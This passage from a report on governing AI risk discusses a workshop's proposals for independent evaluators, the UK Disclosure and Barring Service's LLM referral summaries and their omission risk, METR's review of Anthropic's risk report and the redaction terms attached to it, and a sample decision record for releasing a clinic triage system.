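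### What the 2026 workshop recommended

Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop about catastrophic risk from AI, which brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper combines their discussion with the researchers' own analysis, so its proposals are informed opinion, and nobody has tested them against alternatives.

Some participants wanted AI developers to produce at least a baseline risk model, which outside evaluators would then test, challenge or extend with their own information. This puts the work on those who know the system and profit from it. But it also lets the developer choose the first list of scenarios, and evaluators may spend their time on those rather than look for others. Evaluators should therefore write their own short list before they read the developer's.

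Participants also thought that no organisation should work for a developer and later audit it, but few organisations have the skills for either job. The paper suggests assigning evaluators at random from a pool. Several clinic networks could do this on a small scale by drawing lots to decide who validates whom, so that no network could choose a lenient validator.

Participants preferred tiered disclosure to publishing everything or nothing. The public would get the main findings, and trusted technical bodies would also see detailed scenarios and parameters, some of which might help attackers. For version C, the public could see the standard and the results, the patient panel could also read anonymised descriptions of missed cases, and the validators would see everything. Some participants added that developers need legal protection to report a risk before they have a remedy.

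The paper doesn't settle how many people should take part. Wide participation can make a decision more legitimate, but it makes agreement harder and gives interest groups more chances to apply pressure. A small expert body is faster but may struggle to win trust or get access to information. The participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independent models, but noted that its need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure.

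Separating the four decisions eases this conflict. The panel and the clinicians can spend two months deciding how many missed cases are tolerable, because they will rarely have to do it again. The decision to halt has to take minutes, so it needs one person with a clear rule.

### Summaries at the Disclosure and Barring Service

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Nearly 110,000 people are on its barred lists. Since 2026 its caseworkers have received an LLM-written summary with each referral that arrives through the online portal. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the transparency record that the DBS published in October.

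The tool extracts key information from the evidence and links each point to its source document. Caseworkers use it at triage, the first look at a case, but still make all the decisions. The DBS guide to referrals describes an initial assessment in which staff consider questions such as whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm. If the criteria aren't met, the case goes no further.

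According to the record, the DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and then on about 140 real cases. But Illingworth found no published figure for how often the summaries are right. The record lists the risks that summaries contain errors or omissions and that caseworkers rely on them too much. It also lists safeguards, including automated checks that each statement follows from the retrieved passages, training, mandatory review of the source material and quality sampling.

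Illingworth's main criticism is convincing. If the software never retrieves the page with the crucial allegation, the summary can still be faithful to everything the software did retrieve and pass every automated check. A caseworker can check a false statement by opening its citation, but has no citation to open for an omission.

The two kinds of error also aren't equally likely to be corrected. Someone whom the DBS intends to bar receives a letter and has eight weeks to respond. If a caseworker wrongly closes a case, the children at risk won't know there was a decision to contest.

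The 140 real cases couldn't have settled the matter, because even if none of their summaries had a serious omission, the true rate could still have been about 2%. At 1,200 cases a month, that is about 25 summaries. Caseworkers are supposed to read the evidence too, so 25 faulty summaries wouldn't mean 25 wrong decisions. The triage team has about 16 people, so each handles three or four cases a day and has roughly two hours for each. That may be enough for a short file but not for a long one.

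Illingworth dismisses the safeguards against over-reliance as instructions to rely on the tool less. That seems too harsh on the quality sampling, which could catch omissions if reviewers read the files before the summaries. They would list the facts that matter in a random sample of files, then check what share of those facts each summary contains. The DBS could publish that share, along with the number of cases that caseworkers would have decided differently. It could also ask survivors of abuse and people who have faced barring which omissions would be unacceptable.

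### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports on its own systems. One section covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to notice dangers. This assessment is about AI but was not produced by an LLM, so it isn't evidence about the accuracy of LLM-based risk models. It does show what an outside reviewer can and can't do.

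In the public version of the August 2026 report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still smaller than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

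The difference of 0.03 is trivial given the uncertainty, but the difference in wording matters. The public read a fairly firm "no" where the private text had "perhaps", on a question for which Anthropic had set an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed.

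METR published its own estimate on the same day as the review, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. So METR didn't prove Anthropic's August figure wrong, and the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

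According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The next table compares this review with a lighter one, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the same report.

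| | Review of 20 October | Reports of 5 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report, scores of unreleased models, training data on progress, and about 15 interviews |
| What METR lacked | Any other internal evidence | Direct use of unreleased models, which it didn't request; Anthropic could also refuse individual requests |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of any non-public information |
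| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review but used none of it, probably because the reviewer had seen little and so had little to reveal. When METR had better access, it could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other AI developers go faster, which is a serious reason but also a convenient one for a company with competitors.

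Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in mid-October, says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes further terms from the announcement: Anthropic can't veto publication and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks the redactions are justified. A broader right to redact applied to the November reports, for which work had begun in August.

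Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's authority, because METR is there by invitation and can't order the company to do anything. But it does have influence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and then published a second review in which it anticipated changes to the report. In the banking guidance's terms, METR has the expertise and much of the independence, but its standing depends on publicity and Anthropic's cooperation.

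The clinic network can adopt the better terms. Its validators should be free to publish without its permission. They should remove only what would identify patients or expose a security flaw, and state whether a removal affects their conclusions.

### A decision record for version C

The one-page record below covers the four decisions. The network wrote the standard before the test and chose then to judge the children's result by the measured figure rather than the lower end of its range. Two panel members argued against that choice and lost. The record includes their objection so that the next group to review the system knows that the result was close and who was worried.

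When the expiry date passes, the clinics go back to spot checks unless somebody signs again, which puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the system. If the network only promised to review version C "regularly", a busy director could postpone the review for years.

| Entry | Version C |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Choose which visits a clinician rereads the next day. It may not replace the pharmacist's check |
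| Version | System version C, with the supplier's model of 9 November 2026, a 10% threshold and the 2026 dose table |
| Standard | Agreed on 16 November 2026 by eight patients and four clinicians. The operator set the limit on flags |
| Evidence | 10,000 visits from December 2026. A statistician and a pharmacist from another hospital group chose them, saw all the logs and received a fixed fee |
| Net benefit (*p* = 5%) | 368 correct flags per 10,000 visits, against 184 for spot checks. Passed |
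| Children | 42 of 60 serious errors found, or 70% (95% interval 57% to 80%); at least 70% required. Passed with nothing to spare |
| Flags | 1,240; limit 1,300. Passed |
| Not known | Whether patients recover better, and how well the system works for babies, who accounted for only 7 of the errors |
| Dissent | Two patients voted against release because the true figure for children may be well below 70% |
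| Response to dissent | Clinicians will reread every child's visit without a recorded weight, flagged or not. The validators will test the children's result again after three months |
| Decision | Release at all clinics on 1 February 2027 |
| Decision-maker | Dr Ruth Okello, medical director |
| Changes allowed | New editions of the dose table, if the system still meets the full standard. Anything else needs a new decision |
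| Expiry | 31 July 2027, or the day the supplier changes the model, if earlier |
| Who can halt use | At one clinic: any duty pharmacist or clinic manager. At all clinics: Dr Okello, the validators, the developers' on-call engineer or the chair of the patient panel. A halt lapses after 48 hours unless Dr Okello confirms it |
| Who can restart it | Dr Okello, after the validators report on the cause |
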